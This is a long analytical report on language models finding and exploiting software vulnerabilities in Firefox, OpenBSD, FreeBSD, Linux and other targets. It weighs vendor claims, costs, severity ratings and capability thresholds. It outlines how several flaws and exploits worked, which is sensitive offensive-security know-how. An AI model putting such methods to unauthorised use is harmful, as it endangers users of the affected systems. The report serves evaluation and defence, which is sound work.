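Static analysis can also examine code that no test has run. A simple tool might flag every use of strcat, even where the text can never be too long. More elaborate tools trace where data comes from and how large it can get, but they must approximate in a large program, so they still miss some flaws and raise false alarms. Schwartz complained about the burden that such alarms place on maintainers, whether they come from an older tool or a language model.

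In the OpenSC case, Claude's first step resembled what a simple static analyser does. It then had to work out whether the text could overflow its buffer. A model with access to a running copy of the program can combine this kind of code reading with testing, and use a fuzzer for part of the work.

The model doesn't read code exhaustively. Two runs on the same file can follow different ideas, and a run that finds nothing doesn't show that the file is safe. Bugs that survived years of fuzzing are good evidence that a model can find things fuzzers miss, but they don't show whether models or fuzzers would find more new bugs for the same money. Claude's unsuccessful fuzzing of Ghostscript and OpenSC is weak evidence against fuzzing, because a short attempt within a single search can't be compared with a long campaign.

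### Why a crash is easier to check than a logic flaw

Carlini and colleagues write that tools such as AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They add that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic reported, and that their own search of FFmpeg had not yet produced a false positive. However, a real bug is not always a vulnerability, and some of the 112 were not. AddressSanitizer can confirm that a program misused its memory on a particular input, but not whether an attacker could supply that input or gain anything by doing so.

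Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* describes a textbook buffer overflow in OpenSC, where a function copied data of any length into a 32-byte buffer. Mythos Preview found it by reading the code, without a test that triggered it. An attacker would have to supply a specially made configuration file to exploit the flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-40528* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity at only 1.0 out of 10. OpenSC fixed it in version 0.27.0.

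Attempting an exploit is sometimes the most reliable way to judge a flaw's severity. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw if they had only read the source code, because one of the system's standard defences should have made it useless to an attacker. The model's attempt to exploit the flaw showed that the defence did not apply to that part of the code.

Logic flaws are harder to confirm because they may not cause an error that a memory checker can detect. For example, a website's code may run without errors even though it wrongly lets people log in without a password. To recognise the flaw, a tester has to know what the website was supposed to do. Documentation may make this clear, but often the maintainer has to decide.

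The testing company Irregular has found flaws of both kinds. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* lists a use-after-free bug in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. A memory checker can confirm such a bug. Irregular also found two flaws in Soft Serve, a program for hosting source code. One was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, possibly to machines the attacker can't reach directly. Servers normally send requests, so a test has to show that this particular request should have been impossible. The maintainers fixed all three flaws.

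Carlini and colleagues believe that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. They report finding many logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password, but acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check on whether such findings are real. When they wrote in April, nobody had patched the web application flaws they had reported, so they withheld the details and readers could not judge the claim. Evidence about logic flaws will depend much more on maintainers' decisions than evidence about crashes does.

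### When only the compiled program is available

Companies often distribute software without its source code, as a compiled program, which is a series of instructions for the processor. The program lacks the programmers' comments and, if the company has "stripped" it, the names of functions and variables. There is also no public history of changes to study, which was much of what helped Claude in Ghostscript.

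For these programs, Carlini and colleagues add a first step in which the model reverse-engineers the compiled program, working out from its instructions what the source code probably looked like. They then give an agent the reconstructed source and the original program and ask it to look for vulnerabilities, checking against the original where appropriate. They run the agent many times, as they do with open-source software.

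The agent needs the original program because a reconstruction can be readable but wrong. If the model mistakes a 64-byte buffer for a 32-byte one, it may find an overflow that does not exist. It could also overlook a real flaw by reconstructing a sensible check that the original program never makes. Testing an input on the original exposes the first mistake but may not expose the second, because the model may not suspect a flaw and so may have no input to test.

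Confirming a vulnerability is also harder without the source code, because AddressSanitizer normally adds its checks during compilation. Recompiling the model's reconstruction would test only the reconstruction. Testers can look for visible crashes in the original program or use slower tools that monitor a compiled program's memory use. Errors that do not crash the program are therefore easier to miss.

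Carlini and colleagues report that this method found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that would let an attacker crash a server remotely or take full control of a smartphone. They worked offline and followed the companies' bug bounty rules. None of the companies had released a patch by April, so the researchers withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some of their documents instead. A hash works like a fingerprint. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it has not been altered since April. Until then, the hash provides no evidence that the flaw is real. Anthropic's claims about compiled programs therefore had much less public support than its claims about open-source software.

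### What a search costs

The cost of a search depends mainly on how many agents run and how many tokens each one uses. An agent uses tokens to read code, reason and process the output of its tests, so longer investigations cost more. Anyone with a fixed budget has to choose between running a few agents long enough to follow difficult ideas and running many that may stop too soon.

Carlini and colleagues ran their system on the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. On average, each finding cost at most a few hundred dollars. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and revealed several important vulnerabilities in addition to a 16-year-old one.

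The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers say this number makes sense only in hindsight. They could not know which run would succeed, so they had to pay for the others too. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, repeating the whole $20,000 search of a thousand runs would miss it about 37% of the time. The true chance per run could be considerably higher or lower, since a single success is not enough to estimate it well.

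Most runs find nothing, even when the aim is only to cause a crash. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It produced 595 crashes in the two least serious categories, about one for every twelve attempts, and far fewer serious ones.

Running agents in parallel saves time but not money, because a thousand simultaneous runs use about as many tokens as a thousand consecutive ones. Checking results with a second model adds relatively little to the cost, because only runs that report a bug are checked. If a thousand runs produced 50 reports and each check cost as much as a run, the checks would add 5% to the cost of the runs.

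Costs are lower when the model already knows where the flaw is. Mythos Preview developed an exploit for an old Linux flaw in half a day for less than $1,000, starting from a public report of the flaw. This figure isn't comparable to the $20,000 for OpenBSD because it doesn't include the cost of searching. The search for new bugs with GPT-5.3-Codex used at least 50 million tokens, but that total isn't enough to calculate the cost, because developers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.

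## What have the searches found?

### Google's Big Sleep

In November 2024 Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a new flaw in SQLite. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model far behind current ones. Google's team used variant analysis, starting from recent changes to SQLite's code and the programmers' descriptions of them. They picked SQLite because another team had found a less serious bug there during a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google Project Zero believed Big Sleep's find was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software.

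SQLite refers to a table's columns by number, and uses −1 to mean the row's own ID. One function used the column number to calculate a position in a short list without allowing for −1, so a one-line query for a particular row ID made it write to memory just before the list. In the version that users would have run, this could corrupt an address that SQLite was about to use.

The agent was checking a different function for a flaw, and its first test failed because its copy of SQLite lacked an extension. It rewrote the test using another feature, and SQLite crashed in a function that it had not been examining. The agent explained the flaw clearly only after the crash. The team points out that human bug hunters often work this way too.

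Existing fuzzers had missed the flaw, partly because of their setup. One tested SQLite without the feature that contained the flaw, and another used an older version of the function. The team then ran a suitable setup for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. This was a fairer comparison, although the fuzzer they used, AFL, works poorly on database queries because SQLite immediately rejects most of AFL's random changes. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

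Attackers already knew about the next SQLite flaw that Google publicised, in 2025. According to Google Cloud, Google's threat-intelligence analysts and Big Sleep together found a critical flaw that attackers were about to use, and stopped them from using it. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* identifies it as CVE-2025-6965. The flaw was still a zero-day, because SQLite's developers did not know about it. But it is weaker evidence of what Big Sleep can find unaided, since the analysts may have had clues about where to look.

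Google's first long list followed in August 2025, with 20 vulnerabilities. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names FFmpeg and the image-processing program ImageMagick among the targets. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* adds printer software and a JavaScript engine, and reports that Google gave all 20 the same priority for fixing but rated their possible impact from low to high. Dataconomy (2025) quotes Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra as saying that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert was involved before Google reported it. The list therefore contains only findings that passed the expert's review, so it doesn't show how often the agent was wrong.

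Google has since made Big Sleep part of routine testing of its Chrome browser. Big Sleep and CodeMender, another Google security agent, check all new changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical, from reaching users. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) gives no running total of the vulnerabilities Big Sleep has found. Counts of public advisories will probably miss those caught before release, because Google's commitment to disclose every security bug covers only bugs that reach the stable version of Chrome.

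The same article reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. Google doesn't break this number down by source, and it is not Big Sleep's total. Chrome's security team has its own search system, which uses several models, and still relies on fuzzing to find bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact. Outside researchers also sent Google more reports in the early months of 2026 than in all of 2025. One bug that Google says was found with Gemini had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and could let an attacker who had taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

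### Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox

Anthropic reported its first large total in February 2026, when it said Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software. Anthropic had validated these flaws, but the total is not limited to flaws that maintainers had accepted. Ben Asher and colleagues repeat the total in their article on Firefox without giving the hours, the cost or a breakdown by severity, so it is much harder to assess than the Firefox project.

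The Firefox project began because researchers wanted a harder test than CyberGym, where Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task by late 2025. They first asked Claude to find known vulnerabilities in older versions of Firefox. Opus 4.6 found a high percentage of them, but some of the public reports may have been in its training data, so the researchers asked it to find unreported flaws in the current version.

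Anthropic started with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, because it is easy to study on its own and has to process code from any website the user visits. Three researchers confirmed the first flaw before Anthropic filed a report with a proposed patch. Meanwhile, Claude produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each case, even if it wasn't sure that a crash mattered for security.

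Claude eventually scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, which led to 112 reports. These contained 22 vulnerabilities, found over two weeks, or about one for every five reports. Mozilla rated 14 of the vulnerabilities "high". It had asked for unfiltered reports, so the ratio should be lower than for a carefully filtered set. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148.

In the separate exploit-writing test, Claude succeeded twice in several hundred runs, at a cost of about $2,000 per success. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding one cost about a tenth as much. They warned that the gap was unlikely to last long.

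### Mythos Preview's tests

Anthropic repeated the Firefox exploit test with Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit in 181 attempts, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains that each model had 250 attempts, five for each starting vulnerability. Several of the 181 successes may therefore exploit the same flaw, but they must cover at least 37 of the 50 starting vulnerabilities. In 29 further attempts, Mythos Preview gained partial control of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the data it is working on, which is a step towards a full exploit.

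Every attempt began with an already-known crash, and the test environment again lacked Firefox's sandbox and other defences. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody has independently replicated it. Both models faced the same conditions, so the jump from two successes to 181 is good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at this task. However, its 72% success rate does not measure how likely it is to break into an ordinary user's browser.

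Another test also required the model to find the flaws. Anthropic took about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. It ran each model once on each of the projects' roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a program. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a complete control-flow hijack (tier 5), in which the attacker controls which instructions the program executes next.

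Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but each had only one crash at tier 3. Mythos Preview had 595 minor crashes (tiers 1 and 2), more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also had a handful of crashes at tiers 3 and 4 and, at the top of the scale, ten full hijacks, all on fully patched programs.

Ten hijacks in 7,000 runs is a low rate, about one in 700. But all ten came from Mythos Preview, and the chance of that would be about one in a thousand if the two models were equally likely to produce a hijack. The test gave each model only one run at each entry point, whereas an attacker targeting one program could try hundreds of times.

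### Flaws in operating systems

Some of the flaws Mythos Preview found were subtle, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. When data goes missing, the receiver can report which later pieces did arrive, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start, an omission that was usually harmless.

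OpenBSD also compared positions in the data using arithmetic that gives wrong answers when the positions are about two billion apart. If an attacker reported a range that started that far away, OpenBSD would delete the only gap on its list and, in the same step, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, crashing the machine. The unchecked start and the faulty arithmetic were dangerous only together, so someone reviewing either piece of code could easily have judged it safe.

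The FreeBSD flaw was more serious because it could give an attacker full control of the machine. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for it without human help. The exploit worked on any server running NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, and the attacker did not need an account. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

Mythos Preview found several memory flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. When it started with an ordinary account on the machine, however, it gained complete control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

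Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, tried to write an exploit for each, and succeeded with more than half. These results are weaker evidence of original skill than the exploits for new flaws, because the flaws were already known and in a few cases the model referred to exploitation guides that other people had published.

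### Firefox 150

Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview is better evidence than Anthropic's own tests, since Mozilla is responsible for the software and had to fix whatever the model found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

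Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases that April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. The last three numbers in its breakdown below are approximate because Mozilla says only that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds.

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
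| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |

Mythos Preview accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fixes. Some of the flaws were very old, including a 20-year-old one in the code that transforms XML documents. Another involved a table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that Firefox could store in the space provided. Fuzzers had missed it for years, although the test case that triggers it is extremely small.

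Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that 271 is more than ten times the 22 vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6. Not all of that increase is due to the new model. Anthropic's researchers found the 22 from outside Mozilla, in a two-week project. Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing equipment and connected it to its existing processes for removing duplicates, rating bugs and getting them fixed. Before Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview, it ran Opus 4.6 on this system and found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla credits both better models and its own better techniques, but nobody has published a test that separates their effects.

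Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if an attacker could trigger it through normal browsing. It relies on typical signs of danger, such as a use-after-free error from AddressSanitizer, and doesn't require anyone to have written an exploit. It prefers to assume that all such flaws are exploitable and spend its time finding and fixing more of them. Most of them would not let an attacker take over a computer on their own, because the attacker would still have to escape from the sandbox. Some of the flaws Mozilla described allowed such an escape. To look for these, the model could alter Firefox's code inside the sandbox, as though an attacker had already taken over that part of the browser.

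Outside researchers had previously escaped from the sandbox by tampering with JavaScript objects that many parts of the browser share. Mozilla responded by making these objects unchangeable by default. In its records of the search, Mozilla saw the model try this route many times without success.

Mozilla's CVE count greatly understated its results because it grouped the bugs it found internally. Three CVEs covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150. The difference between 316 and 271 comes from its other search methods. In the Firefox team's latest newsletter, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2 November), Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves.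 They say Mozilla continues to find bugs with AI models but do not give a new total.

The old grouping may also have made the earlier Firefox results look more important than they were. Anthropic says the 22 vulnerabilities found in February exceeded the number reported from all sources in any month of 2025, but Mozilla's graph shows 20 to 30 fixes in a typical month that year. Anthropic may have counted each group as one vulnerability, in which case its 2025 figures would be too low for a fair comparison with 22 individual bugs. Its statement that the 14 high-severity flaws equalled almost a fifth of those Mozilla fixed in 2025 may have the same problem.

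### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to search their own software for vulnerabilities. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic does not explain who rated these flaws or how many the partners had confirmed. It gives more detail about Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. If the other partners found a similar mix of severities, their total for all severities would be several times larger than 10,000. The partners reasonably want to keep unfixed flaws secret, but for now this leaves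 outsiders with little to check.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and has published much more about the results. By May the scans had produced 23,019 candidate findings, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had reviewed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

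If the same proportion holds for the rest, the 6,202 candidates contain nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. This estimate assumes the reviewed findings were typical. Anthropic had previously described sending the most severe bugs to reviewers first, so the remaining ones could easily have a lower confirmation rate. The 23,019 figure needs even more caution, because most of those findings are less serious and these review rates do not cover them.

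The May results also make Anthropic's earlier assessment of the model look optimistic. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of 198 reviewed reports and came within one level in 98%. They suggested that, if this held, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high ones. In May's results, reviewers lowered 493 of the 1,587 real flaws (about 31%) below "high". The April sample may have included less serious reports, where the model's ratings could have been more accurate, but the larger May sample is a better basis for judging how many of the findings are severe.

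One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that could forge certificates, which browsers and other programs use to check that they have reached the right website. An attacker could have used the exploit to make a fake bank website appear genuine. The flaw now has a patch and a public identifier, CVE-2026-5194.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that the programme was finding many vulnerabilities but complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other companies' models. The tests on OSS-Fuzz and Firefox can't show whether he is right, because they compare Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic cites two academic benchmarks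 in which Mythos Preview did best, but they measure how well models write exploits, and Anthropic supported their development. So Schneier may be right that Mythos Preview is no better at finding flaws, even if it was better at exploiting them.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the project. Anthropic also maintains a dashboard and a public ledger of findings. VulnCheck, a security company, examined the ledger after five months and reported many discrepancies. For example, Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk, so the "reveal" date beside a finding might not be the day readers could first see it. VulnCheck still considered AI tools extremely valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

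### OpenAI's Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI's main search tool is a product for software teams, and much of its work is on code that they are still writing. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company introduced it as Aardvark in a private beta in October 2025. The first version used GPT-5 and did not use fuzzing. It read a whole project and wrote a threat model, a description of what the software needed to protect and where attackers might reach it. It then inspected each new commit (a saved change to the code) and the project's past changes. When it suspected a vulnerability, it tried to trigger the flaw in an isolated environment and proposed a patch for a person to review.

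OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the tool found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of test projects. That is a good result, but OpenAI does not give the number of false alarms, and a tool could find every vulnerability by flagging every line of code. The known vulnerabilities may also have appeared in the model's training data. By launch, Aardvark had also found new vulnerabilities, ten of which had CVE identifiers.

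OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security in March 2026 and released it more widely. In the preceding 30 days, it had scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or about one critical finding per 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding per 114. OpenAI does not say how many of these a person had confirmed, so they are best treated as candidate vulnerabilities.

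The company says that false positives fell by more than half during the beta, and that findings with exaggerated severity fell by over 90%. Without the starting rates, it is hard to know how good the tool had become, because false positives could have fallen from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%.

Anthropic reports a different measure for Claude Security, a similar product. Customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Claude Security's release. A patch is stronger evidence than an alert because it changes the code. However, Anthropic does not give the severity of these flaws or the number of alerts customers dismissed.

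Public evidence exists for only a small fraction of Codex Security's findings. By March it had led to fourteen CVEs in open-source software, two of which someone else had also reported. Most of the identifiers date from 2025, so the fourteen probably include some of the ten from Aardvark's launch, and adding the two totals would count those twice.

These CVEs show that the tool can find more than memory errors. Some are buffer overflows in cryptography software such as GnuTLS. Others are logic flaws, including a way around two-factor login in GOGS, a program for hosting source code, and a service's failure to replace a user's login session after a password change. Readers can look up these cases, whereas Anthropic was still withholding the details of its web-application logic flaws in April.

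## How do new vulnerabilities count towards a model's capability level?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating, partly because Astra had found and exploited zero-days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. Models at High need safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

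### What High and Critical require

A model reaches the High capability level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with a fair level of defence), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Neither condition mentions zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities).

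A model can reach Critical by producing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems, using tools but without human intervention. It also qualifies if, given a high-level goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. Such an attack might use zero-days, but it could also combine stolen passwords and published flaws in a new way.

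A zero-day does not by itself move a model from High to Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* counts models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits as High. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (June 2026) reported that the company's models had found critical vulnerabilities in major browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. Yet *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) rated OpenAI's earlier models no higher than High. To reach Critical, a model must find serious flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working exploits without human guidance.

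GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level without finding a zero-day in real software. OpenAI had set minimum scores on three kinds of test: hacking competitions, a set of known web-application flaws called CVE-Bench, and simulated networks. The model passed all three, completing 12 of the 15 network scenarios. It also found unplanned weaknesses in two of the simulations, including a logging service that exposed secrets, but these were OpenAI's mistakes in building the test. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model was capable enough for High, but applied the level as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was.

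Anthropic's decisions don't correspond neatly to OpenAI's capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised three times between February and May 2026, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, which can be externally reviewed. According to *Section 3*, a summary of part of Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic restricted access to the model because it could be used for both defence and attack. The restriction doesn't show whether Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, although its exploits for major browsers and operating systems make that plausible.

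### Why tests on known bugs lose force

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, the change that fixed it, and compiled versions from before and after the fix. It must write an exploit. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and running code of its choice in any attempt earns full marks for that flaw.

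Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried, but it could have done so without succeeding on every attempt. A model with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five attempts at a given flaw only about once in 400, so it would have roughly a 90% chance of a perfect score. The test also uses V8 on its own rather than a complete browser, where an attacker would have further defences to overcome.

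A perfect score can also reflect memory. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024 and used it to run its own code. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated its score. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, calls the exploit impressive but weaker evidence that the model can solve an unfamiliar problem. That seems right because, although an attacker could benefit from a model's memory of old flaws, the Critical definition concerns unpublished ones.

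Even an uncontaminated test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag problems for this reason, seven months after using such tests to classify GPT-5.3-Codex. Writing new problems in private may not help for long. SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, uses 262 compiled programs derived from 19 that its developers wrote privately. With four tries at each, Astra solved 99.2% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

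To reduce the chance that models would recall the flaws from training, OpenAI built a replacement for ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days, which could not have come from published reports, and used them in its exploits. However, OpenAI designed the test around known flaws, so the two finds do not show how often Astra discovers new ones.

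Some tests of exploit writing would give no credit for discovering a zero-day. ExploitGym has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. A model passes a task only if it runs its own code on the target and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw, so a model that broke in through a zero-day would fail. This rule makes sense for measuring how well models exploit a given bug, but it could hide the ability that matters most for the Critical level. Models still have room to improve on ExploitGym. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, Astra scored 42.4%, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November, scored 48.5%.

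OpenAI's Sandbox Bench measures the use of new flaws more directly. It has 22 targets, modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally to run code, read files and control network traffic. All but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra broke into ten of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. The results also include failures, which a list of successful finds leaves out. Astra got into four of the five programs that run code but only five of the fourteen that read files. OpenAI does not rely on any of this software as its only defence, so the ten successes are weak evidence of how Astra would fare against a system with several layers of protection.

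### Astra's browser and operating-system tests

OpenAI tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the machine. OpenAI gave it a goal, the source code, compiled copies of the software and common research tools such as debuggers. Astra could also search the web and use up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised the tests but could not guide the research. In most AI-assisted vulnerability work a person does guide it, so these tests come much closer to the "without human intervention" part of the Critical definition.

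After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The victim only had to open an HTML file. The experts then discovered that the copy of the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours.

Only the second result counts towards Critical, because people use the stable release. A better figure for the whole job is 41 hours, because Astra already had a nearly suitable exploit when the 12 hours began. If all 64 available subagents ran throughout, that would be more than 2,600 hours of agent work, but OpenAI doesn't say how many did. It seems fair to call the exploit Astra's own work, because the experts gave Astra a new target but, as far as OpenAI's account shows, no help in reaching it.

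The mistake with the browser also shows how much a model's capability level depends on whether the target counts as "hardened". Experts at a well-funded laboratory chose the target and still didn't notice that defences were missing until after the model had succeeded. If they had stopped at 29 hours, they would have had a real zero-day exploit but much weaker evidence for Critical.

In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This is a local attack, so the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. OpenAI's accounts of the exploit differ. The system card reports that Astra found several new flaws and used one of them to complete the exploit, while *Path to Astra* describes a chain of several flaws. Chaining flaws usually takes more skill, but the result is serious either way. Nobody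 outside OpenAI can tell which account is correct until the company publishes the details.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular's tests of Astra covered many more targets. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a goal that it can verify, such as running code on a server, but doesn't plant a flaw or prepare a route to the goal. Some challenges may require a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

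| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but its predictions do not match these models' results. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the bottom three levels. A low score on medium challenges is therefore poor evidence that harder targets are safe.

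The vulnerabilities vary widely in severity. In a widely used open-source database, Astra found a memory flaw that would let an attacker on the network run commands with the database server's privileges. It also exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. To find this, it reverse-engineered the phone's software and tested the idea on its own databases before touching the target message.

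Irregular did not see Astra compromise a fully hardened target. This seems to contradict OpenAI's results, but differences between the tests could explain it. OpenAI gave Astra web access, whereas Irregular tested it without the public internet. The targets also differed, and neither organisation has published enough detail to show whether they meant the same thing by "hardened". Gooding rightly warns against treating the two evaluations as one. Irregular's work is still useful independent support for the claim that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in real products, although Irregular cooperated with OpenAI on it.

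### From a few successes to many systems

The definition of Critical calls for "many" systems, and a browser and a kernel are only two. OpenAI did not pick them at random from all hardened critical systems, but even if it had, a model able to break into only 22% of such systems would succeed against both about 5% of the time, so two successes can't rule out a rate that low. OpenAI also refers to "several" long evaluations but gives results for only these two targets, so readers cannot tell whether Astra failed against others.

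However, 22% might still count as "many", because the word refers to a number rather than a share, and there are so many hardened systems that breaking into a fifth of them would be a disaster. Browsers and kernels are also among the most carefully defended programs, so a model that can break into them could probably break into plenty of less prominent software. The argument is weaker for systems such as industrial controllers, which may run on unusual hardware and whose source code an attacker may not have. Astra's skill at reverse engineering makes the lack of source code less of an obstacle, but OpenAI has not reported a comparable test on such equipment.

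Across all the evaluations, Astra broke into well over a dozen targets, including browsers, databases, a phone and the programs in Sandbox Bench, which is decent evidence for "many". But most of these targets lacked some of the defences they would have in normal use, or their makers never intended them to stand alone. The evidence for "hardened" comes mainly from OpenAI's browser and kernel tests. No published evaluation shows Astra breaking into many systems that were all fully hardened.

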